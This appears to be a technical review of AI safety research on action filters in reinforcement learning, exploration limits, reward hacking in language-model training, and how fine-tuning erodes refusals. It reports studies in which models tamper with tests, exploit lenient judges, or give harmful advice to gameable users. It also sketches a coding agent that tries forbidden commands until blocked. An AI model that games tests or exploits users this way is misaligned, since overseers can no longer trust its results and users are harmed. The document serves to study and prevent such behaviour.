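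A large enough penalty on the correction can reverse the drift. If the designers subtract a weight times the square of the excess speed from the reward, the best average proposal is about 8.9 with a weight of 0.1, still over the limit, and about 7.8 with a weight of 1.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of attaching a projection filter. It can be part of the environment, so that the learner sends out a proposal and sees only what follows. Or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that training takes derivatives through the filter. In that case the update is a product:

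(change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal) × (change in proposal per change in weights)

When the policy proposes any speed above the limit, the executed speed stays at 8, so the middle factor is zero and so is the whole product. With several dimensions, only part of the product becomes zero. A drone flying at an angle towards a wall gets no signal about its motion into the wall but can still learn about its motion along the wall.

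When the filter is in the environment, a second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of each proposal. A perfect critic would give every speed above 8 the same value, so its slope there would again be zero. Real critics always have errors, and Markgraf and colleagues argue that these may help, because they can leave some slope for the policy to follow.

Treating the filter as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy provably give the same optimal value, and for some algorithms with random policies every update is identical too. The two arrangements differ for policies that always make the same proposal in the same situation. With TD3, an algorithm of this type, several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge, and the environment version was clearly better on three of four tasks. The remedy was again a penalty on the distance between proposed and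 executed actions. Adding the penalty directly to the policy's loss brings proposals only to the edge of the safe set, while a separate critic that predicts future penalties can bring them into the interior. With the better of these two repairs, the policy version matched or beat the penalized environment version on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

A filter placed "in the policy" is still a fixed layer on top of the learned network, so its presence doesn't mean the agent has learned the safety rule. If someone removed that layer, the agent would take whatever actions the network proposes.

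### Snake without the shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens when a shield is removed, using a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a probabilistic shield checked the available corridors. A strict version blocked those with a collision risk above 1%, and a permissive one blocked those above 50%. Some shields only blocked corridors, while others also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked corridor, the same as for losing a game.

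During training, every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training to play 1,000 games with the shield off, and in those games the shielded agents earned less than the unshielded one. In a version of the game that rewarded cautious play, the agents trained with the silent shield or the permissive penalizing shield failed to learn the safety rule. The agent trained with the strict penalizing shield had far fewer collisions than these two, but the unshielded agent still did better overall. In a version that rewarded cutting off the opponent, the unshielded agent's lead was wider, and even the agent trained with the strict penalizing shield learned to avoid collisions less well than the unshielded agent, which had experienced real ones. The table gives the final results for this version.

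| Shield during training | Wins per 1,000 games, shield on | Wins per 1,000 games, shield off | Wins lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Silent, strict | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Penalizing, strict | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Penalizing, permissive | 925 | 741 | 184 |

With the shield on, the snake never lost by colliding, only by reaching its apples too slowly. All four agents performed about equally well with the shield, so a designer who tested them only that way would have had no warning of problems without it.

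Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learned less from the penalty than from a collision because the penalty came too early. The shield penalizes a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, and the agent may find it hard to connect that move with the danger. The agents' strategy may be another reason. All three shielded agents neglected the apples and concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which means getting close to it. That strategy is sensible while the shield handles the risk, but the agent is left with it when the shield is removed.

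The comparison also favours the unshielded agent in one respect. It could collide any number of times without harm, and the reward counted every collision.

### A drone that can't fly without its filter

A policy's dependence on its filter can cause more than a few extra collisions. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. Their filter makes the smallest correction that keeps an escape plan available. They changed ordinary training in three ways: they filtered the actions, penalized the square of each correction, and started every episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan.

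With the combination, the drone broke a limit in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for drones trained without the filter, and it needed far fewer steps to learn the task. But the size of the penalty greatly affected how well the policy performed on its own. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
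| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone flew well with the filter but could hardly follow the path without it, because the policy's proposed actions worked only after the filter corrected them. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence and lowered the filtered return by less than 2%, although results without the filter varied widely at that setting. Filtered return was highest at a penalty of 1, so a designer who considered only that measure would have chosen a policy that was almost useless without the filter.

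A policy that can fly without a filter may still be unsafe without one. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, every policy broke the limits, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. The violations were partly due to the task, because the figure of eight was slightly larger than the permitted area and following it exactly meant leaving that area.

At least one team reports a policy that stayed safe without its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a humanoid robot trained with a filter and an extra reward term, both based on a *control barrier function*, a mathematical test of whether a system is staying inside its safe region. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running. An agent can therefore learn caution behind a filter, at least when the reward also encourages the behavior the filter enforces, though the Snake results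 show that such a reward term isn't always enough.

### Keeping the filter on

Supporters of filters can answer that none of this matters if nobody removes the filter. A car with power steering is hard to steer when the system fails, and engineers respond by making the system reliable. On this view, a policy that relies on its filter has adapted correctly to the environment it will run in. The optimality theorem for perfect filters also assumes that the same filter is present in training and deployment.

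Recent robotics work supports this reply well. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to cause accidents, then trained the playing policy behind it with no penalty when the filter intervened, and kept the filter on afterwards. In simulation this policy won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best of the baselines, which learned safety and play together.

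Wu and colleagues also gave the baselines the same filter after training. This made them up to 22.4 percentage points safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the strongest baseline's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. Its policy had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing moves that the filter overrode.

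*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, trained to walk near areas it must not enter, such as the space around a person. The policy learned from the task reward alone while a learned filter corrected its actions. The humanoid stayed out of the protected areas in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.37% for a policy without a filter, and kept 97% of that policy's return. On a simpler driving task, training the policy without the filter and adding it later cut the return by more than half, from 19.2 to 9.0. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found a smaller effect with a simulated car, which earned 28% less reward when trained without the filter.

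So training without the filter also has a drawback if the robot will later need one. But these results depend on the filter being correct as well as switched on. In Wu and colleagues' simulated games, the robot with the filter still broke a safety rule in about 10% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues also say that their controller has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

The policy's proposals matter more as the filter gets worse. Suppose a filter fails on one step in 1,000, whatever the policy does. A policy that proposes unsafe actions on half of all steps will then take one about once in 2,000 steps. A policy that proposes them on only 1% of steps will take one about once in 100,000. A designer who plans to keep an imperfect filter on permanently therefore still has a good reason to penalize blocked actions.

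### Agents that start out cautious

The reply is right for a machine whose filter is accurate and can't be separated from its policy, such as a robot that stops when the filter fails. When the policy may have to act alone, the objection is right only if training without the filter would have taught it to avoid harm better. It did in Snake, where the agent lost 50 or 100 points whenever it collided. An agent whose reward ignores the harm learns nothing useful from causing it, and if the harmful action also earns more reward, an unfiltered agent learns to prefer it.

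That second situation is common for language-model agents, which, unlike these robots, start with some caution. In the two-action example, the unsafe action earned 2 more than the safe one, and training at β = 0.25 without a filter raised its probability from 1% to about 97%. If a filter instead replaces the unsafe action with the safe one and credits the proposal with the resulting reward, the advantage of 2 disappears, and the best policy still proposes the unsafe action 1% of the time. The missing signal that prevents an agent from learning caution can therefore also preserve the caution it started with. If someone then removed the filter, this agent would be far safer than the one trained without it, at least until further training let it discover the unsafe action's higher reward.

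This protection is fragile because it relies on the KL penalty to keep the 1% from changing, and many recent training recipes have dropped that penalty. Filters around language models also rarely substitute a safe action silently. A coding agent that tries a forbidden command usually gets an error message and carries on. When the reward depends only on whether the final program passes its tests, an attempt that includes a blocked command and then succeeds gets the same reward as one that never tried it. The agent could learn to try the forbidden command first and use another method when it is refused. That habit only slows the agent a little while the filter is on, but the command will run once the filter is removed.

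Developers can't assume that the filter will always be there, because they may release the same weights with different safeguards for different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But they can easily test whether the policy depends on the filter by turning it off, as Könighofer and colleagues did every 10,000 steps. A sandbox with fake files and accounts makes this test safe, whereas it would be too dangerous with a real drone over a crowd.

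A useful comparison would train three copies of one cautious model on the same tasks, one with no filter, one with a filter that only blocks, and one with a filter whose blocks also reduce the reward. Some tasks should contain a harmful shortcut that makes the tests fail later, and others a harmful shortcut that the tests don't detect. If the Snake result holds here, the copy trained without a filter will be the safest on the first kind of task, because it will have learned from the failures. On the second kind, the two-action example implies that the unfiltered copy will take the shortcut most often. The starting model's rate of attempts is the baseline for both kinds. If the copy trained with the blocking filter exceeds that rate on either kind, training has made it less cautious and the filter has hidden the change. The penalized copy should also be checked on tasks with no sign of a filter,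 since it may have learned to avoid forbidden commands only where it expects them to be blocked.

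## Does a safe starting policy limit what training discovers?

A safe starting policy can keep an agent from trying dangerous actions, much as an action filter does, but without any extra component. In on-policy training, the model learns only from outputs it samples itself, so training can't reinforce a harmful strategy until the model produces it. A starting policy that makes the strategy very rare therefore acts as an *exploration filter*. Unlike the anchor, this filter doesn't need a KL penalty.

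### From one sample to a habit

Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that the shortcut appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

The coding runs by Wong and colleagues used 256 responses per step, which gives a chance of about 2.5% in a single step and about 92% over 100 steps, or 25,600 responses.

| Starting probability | 256 samples | 25,600 samples | 102,400 samples |
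|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 2.5% | 10% |

The protection is therefore a delay, and its length depends on how much training the developer does. A single appearance of the shortcut rarely changes the policy much, though. As in the drone example, the average update to the shortcut's score is p(1 − p) times its reward advantage, where p is the shortcut's probability. When p is small, this update is roughly proportional to p. The effect of a given score change on p is also roughly proportional to p, so p grows at a rate roughly proportional to p².

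Under this rule, the shortcut takes half of the delay to become twice as common. The next doubling takes a quarter of the delay and the one after that an eighth. When 90% of the delay has passed, the shortcut still appears only once in 1,000 attempts, so a developer who read 100 outputs would have a 90% chance of missing it.

The total delay is inversely proportional to the shortcut's starting probability, so making the shortcut 1,000 times rarer makes the delay 1,000 times longer. The same reduction, from one in 1,000 to one in a million, only doubled the reward needed to overcome a KL anchor. But the delay rule assumes that the shortcut's reward advantage stays constant and that learning on other tasks doesn't affect it.

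Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this delay with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, using other language models to judge the answers. The judges wrongly accepted some kinds of worthless answer. They defined the *exposure* of each kind as how often the starting model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs did it first exploit the kind that the judge accepted most often.

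The delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. Before exploitation took hold, the model had received reward for between 234 and 804 answers of the winning kind. Lyu and colleagues had to add such answers to the fine-tuning data because the original model produced only 19 in 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. A run without these additions produced five in 76,800 responses, and no exploitation followed. At the original rate, collecting 234 would take more than 8,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every one. The rate would rise during training, so the real delay might be a few thousand steps, but the runs lasted only 300.

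### What else sets the delay

A model's initial hacking rate predicts the spread of hacking less well when the training recipe also changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) compared 325 coding runs and found that a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its responses were hacks. Sampling more responses per problem could make a model reach that point sooner. Four problem orderings chosen with a simulator of the training process delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orderings.

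These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared loopholes within a run, where the recipe was the same for every loophole. Across recipes, the reward advantage varies as well. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted hack counted about 2.6 times as much in the update as on easy ones. Deng and colleagues likewise found that moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking start earlier, possibly because correct answers became scarce just as the model was discovering hacks.

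A model may also be able to hack but rarely try. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen fell below 5%. An exploration filter depends on how rarely the model hacks without being told to look, so a change of prompt can weaken the filter without changing the model.

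### Users who want bad advice

Hacking a maths judge doesn't conflict much with a model's safety training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied harmful behaviour that conflicts with it more. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding replies according to a simulated user's predicted satisfaction. Half of the users were *gameable*, meaning harmful or one-sided replies could win their approval. The others wanted careful or balanced answers.

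In Therapy Talk, the model plays a therapist to people with ongoing problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot, and people ask it whether to start something risky. One trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model's plan to take up smoking to stay thin, but offered a worried new parent healthier ways to manage stress. In Political Question-Answer, the risk is that the model agrees with the user's ideology.

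Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour, or how closely it matched the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues subtracted the average score for other users from the average for gameable users and took the largest gap during training. The gap measures selective exploitation, so a model that gave everyone equally bad advice would have a gap of zero.

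The table gives rank correlations with this gap across the 11 models. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful safety benchmark would have a strongly negative correlation in every row.

| Environment | Model size | Sycophancy benchmark | Jailbreak benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | +0.31 | −0.09 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | −0.87 | +0.07 |
| Political Question-Answer | +0.72 | −0.57 | +0.21 |

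Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk result only after they also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that encouragement will please the user.

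Most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict exploitation. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) had almost no relation to exploitation in Therapy Talk or Action Advice. A test of sycophancy predicted exploitation well in Action Advice, where the model earned reward by telling people what they wanted to hear. DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination, correlated significantly with exploitation in two environments, but in opposite directions.

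Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training, in Therapy Talk. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with 7 billion parameters exploited them little or not at all. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent the exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training, but the base models also lacked the rest of chat training, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

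### What the advice experiments leave open

One model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, behaved as the simple growth rule predicts. It showed no selective exploitation in Therapy Talk for the first half of training, so a developer who had stopped at that point would have called it safe. Its selective exploitation then rose sharply and overtook that of the two smaller Qwen models.

Rarity doesn't explain the differences between environments, though. Before training, the more capable models within a family usually gave harmful replies a lower probability relative to safe ones, even in the environments where larger models later exploited users more. Sampling 100 replies from each model before training didn't help predict the outcome either, but a sample that small would usually miss a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000.

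In Therapy Talk, safe replies could also earn high rewards, for instance through a warm tone or good questions. Larger models found these replies and had little to gain from harmful ones. The result shows that a cautious model can settle on a safe strategy when one is highly rewarded, but not how long its caution would last if only harmful advice earned high rewards.

An exploration filter can also keep an agent from finding the safe strategy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* are small test environments in which the reward is a proxy that leaves out part of what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models in these environments settled into strategies that earned the proxy reward before discovering the safe strategy. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

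### Training data from another source

If training uses another model's outputs, the student can learn behaviour that it would almost never have sampled itself. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that off-policy training and supervised fine-tuning therefore bypass the protection of a safe starting policy, but they tested neither. They infer it partly from earlier work by Williams and colleagues, who sampled 160 conversations at a time from the model being trained and kept the 10 best and 10 worst. One harmful conversation is 0.6% of that sample, but if it scores among the 10 best, it becomes 5% of the training data. Those data still came from the model itself, and GRPO also strongly reinforces rare high-scoring responses, so comparing the two methods gives only weak evidence about training on outside data.

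*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Models must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and they return both a solution file and the file that tests it. A model can earn the proxy reward by solving the problem or by tampering with either file. A separate arithmetic check, which is not part of the reward, shows which it did.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to eight models without any fine-tuning. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the task. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Right after fine-tuning on this set, most of the six resistant models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B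 and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

A larger share of bad examples weakened the protection further. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate, which had stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning, now reached about 80% with every set, and the share of hacks affected only how soon it got there. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the share seems to matter more than the number.

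The examples also determined how the models cheated. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B model almost always changed the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without examples, changed the problem instead. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

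### Four ways to stop a seeded hack

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model. The simplest was to delete the hacking examples before fine-tuning.

| Remedy | Hacking | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hacks from the fine-tuning data | near zero throughout | about 78%, the best result |
| Penalize hacks during reinforcement learning | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
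| Forbid tampering in the prompt | below 20% | about 40% with mild wording, none with strict wording |
| Inoculation prompting | almost none once the instruction is removed | falls early, then partly recovers |

Penalties worked well here because comparing the files before and after reveals any tampering, so the detector had no blind spots for training to exploit, as a monitor can have. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a hack still earned a reward of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, more than a failed attempt earned. The largest penalty worked best. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

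*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach to an exploration filter. Developers prompt the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove that instruction afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model then associates the hack with an unusual prompt instead of with ordinary use. In Countdown-Code, the model almost always hacked with the instruction and almost never without it.

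According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A prompt that resembles the training instruction can also bring the bad behaviour back, even if the prompt means the opposite. A model trained on clean data has not learned a hack that such a prompt could reactivate.

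Deleting the hacks requires a reliable check of every example once, before training, while a penalty requires a detector throughout training. However, clean data can't remove a tendency that a model already has, like that of the two models that learned to hack without any fine-tuning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a repair for such a model, which turns early cases of reward hacking into midtraining examples where the model reconsiders its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. The developers found that this improved the model's alignment.

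### Ways to shorten the delay

Training can reach a rare behaviour sooner if part of that behaviour earns reward. Suppose a shortcut takes two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in 100, so the whole shortcut appears once in 10,000 attempts. If the first step earns reward by itself, training may raise its probability to one in two, and the whole shortcut then appears once in 200 attempts. The chance of seeing it in a batch of 256 attempts rises from 2.5% to 72%.

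Developers create such stepping stones deliberately to teach useful skills. *h1* (2025) trained a model on progressively longer chains of problems and reports correct solutions that the original model didn't reach in 128 attempts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for rewarding models for finding new and varied behaviour. Either method could uncover harmful strategies along with useful ones if the reward has a loophole.

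Ordinary training can also make a rare behaviour rarer, because reinforcing other responses lowers its probability while the model isn't sampling it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that finite sampling can narrow what a model produces, but that long training can shift the model towards rare responses with high rewards. More training doesn't always increase hacking, as Wong and colleagues found on easy problems.

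### What longer runs would have to show

Each run by Eshuijs and colleagues sampled about 3,000 responses, including roughly 1,500 to gameable users. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 14% chance of appearing at least once among those 1,500. A model that stayed safe may therefore never have produced the reply, and even one or two rewarded examples would probably not have changed the model's behavior. A laboratory that sampled 100 million responses would expect about 10,000 such replies.

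Longer runs could show whether the protection lasts or only delays harmful behaviour, if researchers counted how often the model had been rewarded for that behaviour. If it is only a delay, the larger chat models should eventually show the late jump seen in the 4-billion-parameter model, and those with rarer harmful replies should show it later. If a model stayed safe after hundreds of rewarded harmful replies, something other than the rarity of those replies would be protecting it. The model may have found a safe strategy that earns as much reward, so some runs would need a reward that safe replies can't satisfy.

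Researchers would also have to track the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of harmful replies, because it could rise tenfold while sampled replies still looked harmless. Under the simple growth rule, such a rise would mean that most of the delay was already over.

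## Does trained-in safety survive later training for other goals?

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves safely. They teach it mathematics, coding or tool use, and customers may fine-tune it again on their own data. This later training often has nothing to do with safety, but it can still change any caution stored in the model's weights.

Early evidence on refusals of harmful requests was discouraging. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that a small number of harmful examples could undo its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it, though less, so the model lost some of its caution without anyone trying to remove it.

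### How fast refusals can disappear

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this erosion in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took each model as released, along with versions they had given extra safety training, and fine-tuned them all on ordinary instructions and answers. Some runs changed all the weights, while others used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They then sent each fine-tuned model harmful requests and used a judge model to count the unsafe replies. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for Llama.

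| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The Qwen versions with extra safety training also started at 0% and reached 67.5% and 72.4% after 100 examples. Extra safety training gave little protection, and the Llama version with 256 extra examples ended up worse than the released model.

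These rates may overstate what usually happens. Training all the weights also cut the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, whereas the adapter left it at 68.2%. A developer who noticed such a large drop would probably start again with gentler settings.

### Why so little training can undo a refusal

Later training may undo safety training easily because safety training changes very little of what a model writes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared the safety-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B with its base version on harmful requests. They identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had increased most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". When they raised the scores of these tokens in the base model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores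 of 50 random tokens instead, the share was 35.0%. If a refusal depends on a few words near the start of a reply, later training can remove it just by making those words less likely.

Wang and colleagues used this finding to design a narrower penalty. They found that an ordinary KL penalty was either too weak to preserve refusals or so strong that the model couldn't learn its new task. They therefore penalized changes only in the safety tokens, weighting each token by how much safety training had raised its probability. Even when up to 10% of the training data was harmful, attacks succeeded 6% to 9% of the time on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another, and the model lost little accuracy on the new task. Their penalty is a forward divergence, which resists the complete loss of a safe behaviour.

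*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It argues that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of the weights towards the directions that a model's refusals depend on, even though fine-tuning on an unrelated task may well begin with almost no movement in those directions. If refusals depended on ten directions in a space of eight billion weights, for example, a random update would put only about one part in 800 million of its squared length into them.

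The argument resembles the motion of a car that starts from rest. Let x be the distance the weights have moved along a sensitive direction after training for a time t. At first x isn't growing, but the curvature supplies a steady acceleration γ, so

x ≈ ½γt²

The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, at a rate set by λ, the steepness of the safety loss in that direction:

½λx² ≈ λγ²t⁴ / 8

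Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checks safety early in a run could see almost no change and wrongly expect the rest to be as harmless. A defence that removes only the dangerous part of the first updates would fail for the same reason. However, the theory assumes that the starting model is already optimal on the safety behaviour, and it describes only small, early changes, so it can't predict when a particular model will start to comply with harmful requests.

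Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its final layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They checked which opening words the model favoured after each layer. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. Copying the safe model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. That figure is less informative than it looks, because only the read-out of the next word comes after the final layer, so copying the activity there carries over nearly everything.

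The speed of recovery is better evidence that the model could still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to recognize harmful requests, so it must have kept most of that ability. Starting each reply with an apology, without any retraining, also cut one version's unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

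These explanations are compatible, since a change in a few sensitive directions could act through the last layers and affect a few opening words. They also suggest why adapters only postpone the problem. An adapter initially limits how far the weights move, but the Llama results show that it no longer contains the drift after 5,000 examples.

Damage from harmful data seems harder to repair. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small vision-language model to give racially stereotyped answers about photographs of people. On unrelated questions about images, its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100, and it still reached 39.1 when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. About ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the model's internal activity, which suggests that the bad behaviour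 has a simple common source. However, activity during ordinary answers may be similarly concentrated. Retraining on harmless answers reduced the misalignment substantially but didn't remove it.

### Safety training that lasted

Refusing harmful requests is only one kind of safety, and it may not be the most important kind for an agent. A user might ask an agent to free up disk space without mentioning which files matter. The request is legitimate, but the agent could cause harm by deleting files the user needs.

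*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this kind of safety with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which earned 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

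Plaut used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already trained all four for safety, but the models still scored poorly, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness. Both stages used direct preference optimization on pairs of recorded attempts, mostly by other models. Plaut kept half the tasks for testing and used different models to label the training pairs and score the tests.

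To measure what survived, Plaut defined a *persistence ratio*:

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A ratio of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and a ratio of 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5 and both in sequence gave 2.34, the ratio would be 0.84. Plaut didn't use the original model as the baseline because its score depends on how its developers happened to train it.

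The ratio averaged 0.84, both at β = 0.1 and with a weaker anchor at β = 0.05. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

The result combines persistence with the effect of an anchor, because the reference policy in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Plaut replies that the first stage had an equally strong anchor to the original model, yet changed behaviour much more. The anchor was also just as strong when the stages were reversed, and what the model learned first almost vanished. These are good reasons to think the anchor isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how much safety would have survived without it. The anchor may have been strong enough to resist a weak push towards unsafe behaviour but too weak to resist a strong push towards safe behaviour.

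Plaut also trained only adapters, which protected refusals at first in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Larger adapters gave Plaut roughly the same results as smaller ones, but there was not enough memory to test training all the weights. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. A second stage in which the model learned nothing would have a perfect persistence ratio, so the ratio means little without the gain in helpfulness, which was only modest here.

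Another possibility is that the models stayed cautious because caution can still score well on the new goal, helpfulness. An agent that looks up the missing information before acting can earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness, and one that lays out clear options for the user still typically earns 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. But the trained models didn't learn the best of these strategies. Across all the training sequences, gains in safety were correlated with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), even when Plaut trained for both at once.

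### When the new reward is unrelated to safety

How much a new goal threatens old caution should depend on whether unsafe behaviour helps to achieve it. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, put this into a formula for RLVR. They sort a model's possible responses to a prompt into types, each with a fixed chance g of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance s of being safe. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each type by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. If E is an average under the reference policy, the safety rate after training is

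E[s × w] / E[w]

Subtracting the original safety rate, E[s], gives the change:

covariance of s and w / E[w]

At the exact optimum, the drift equals this quantity, which Cho and colleagues present as an upper limit on the drift's size. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change, as with the two equally rewarded bug fixes earlier.

Suppose instead that a coding agent takes an unsafe route in 1% of attempts, and that this route always passes the tests while the safe one passes half the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of the unsafe route grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the agent takes it 60% of the time. Cho and colleagues also prove that the safety rate can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is about 5.9 here. No rate can change by more than 1 anyway, so this limit guarantees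 nothing in cases like this one, where an unsafe shortcut earns more reward.

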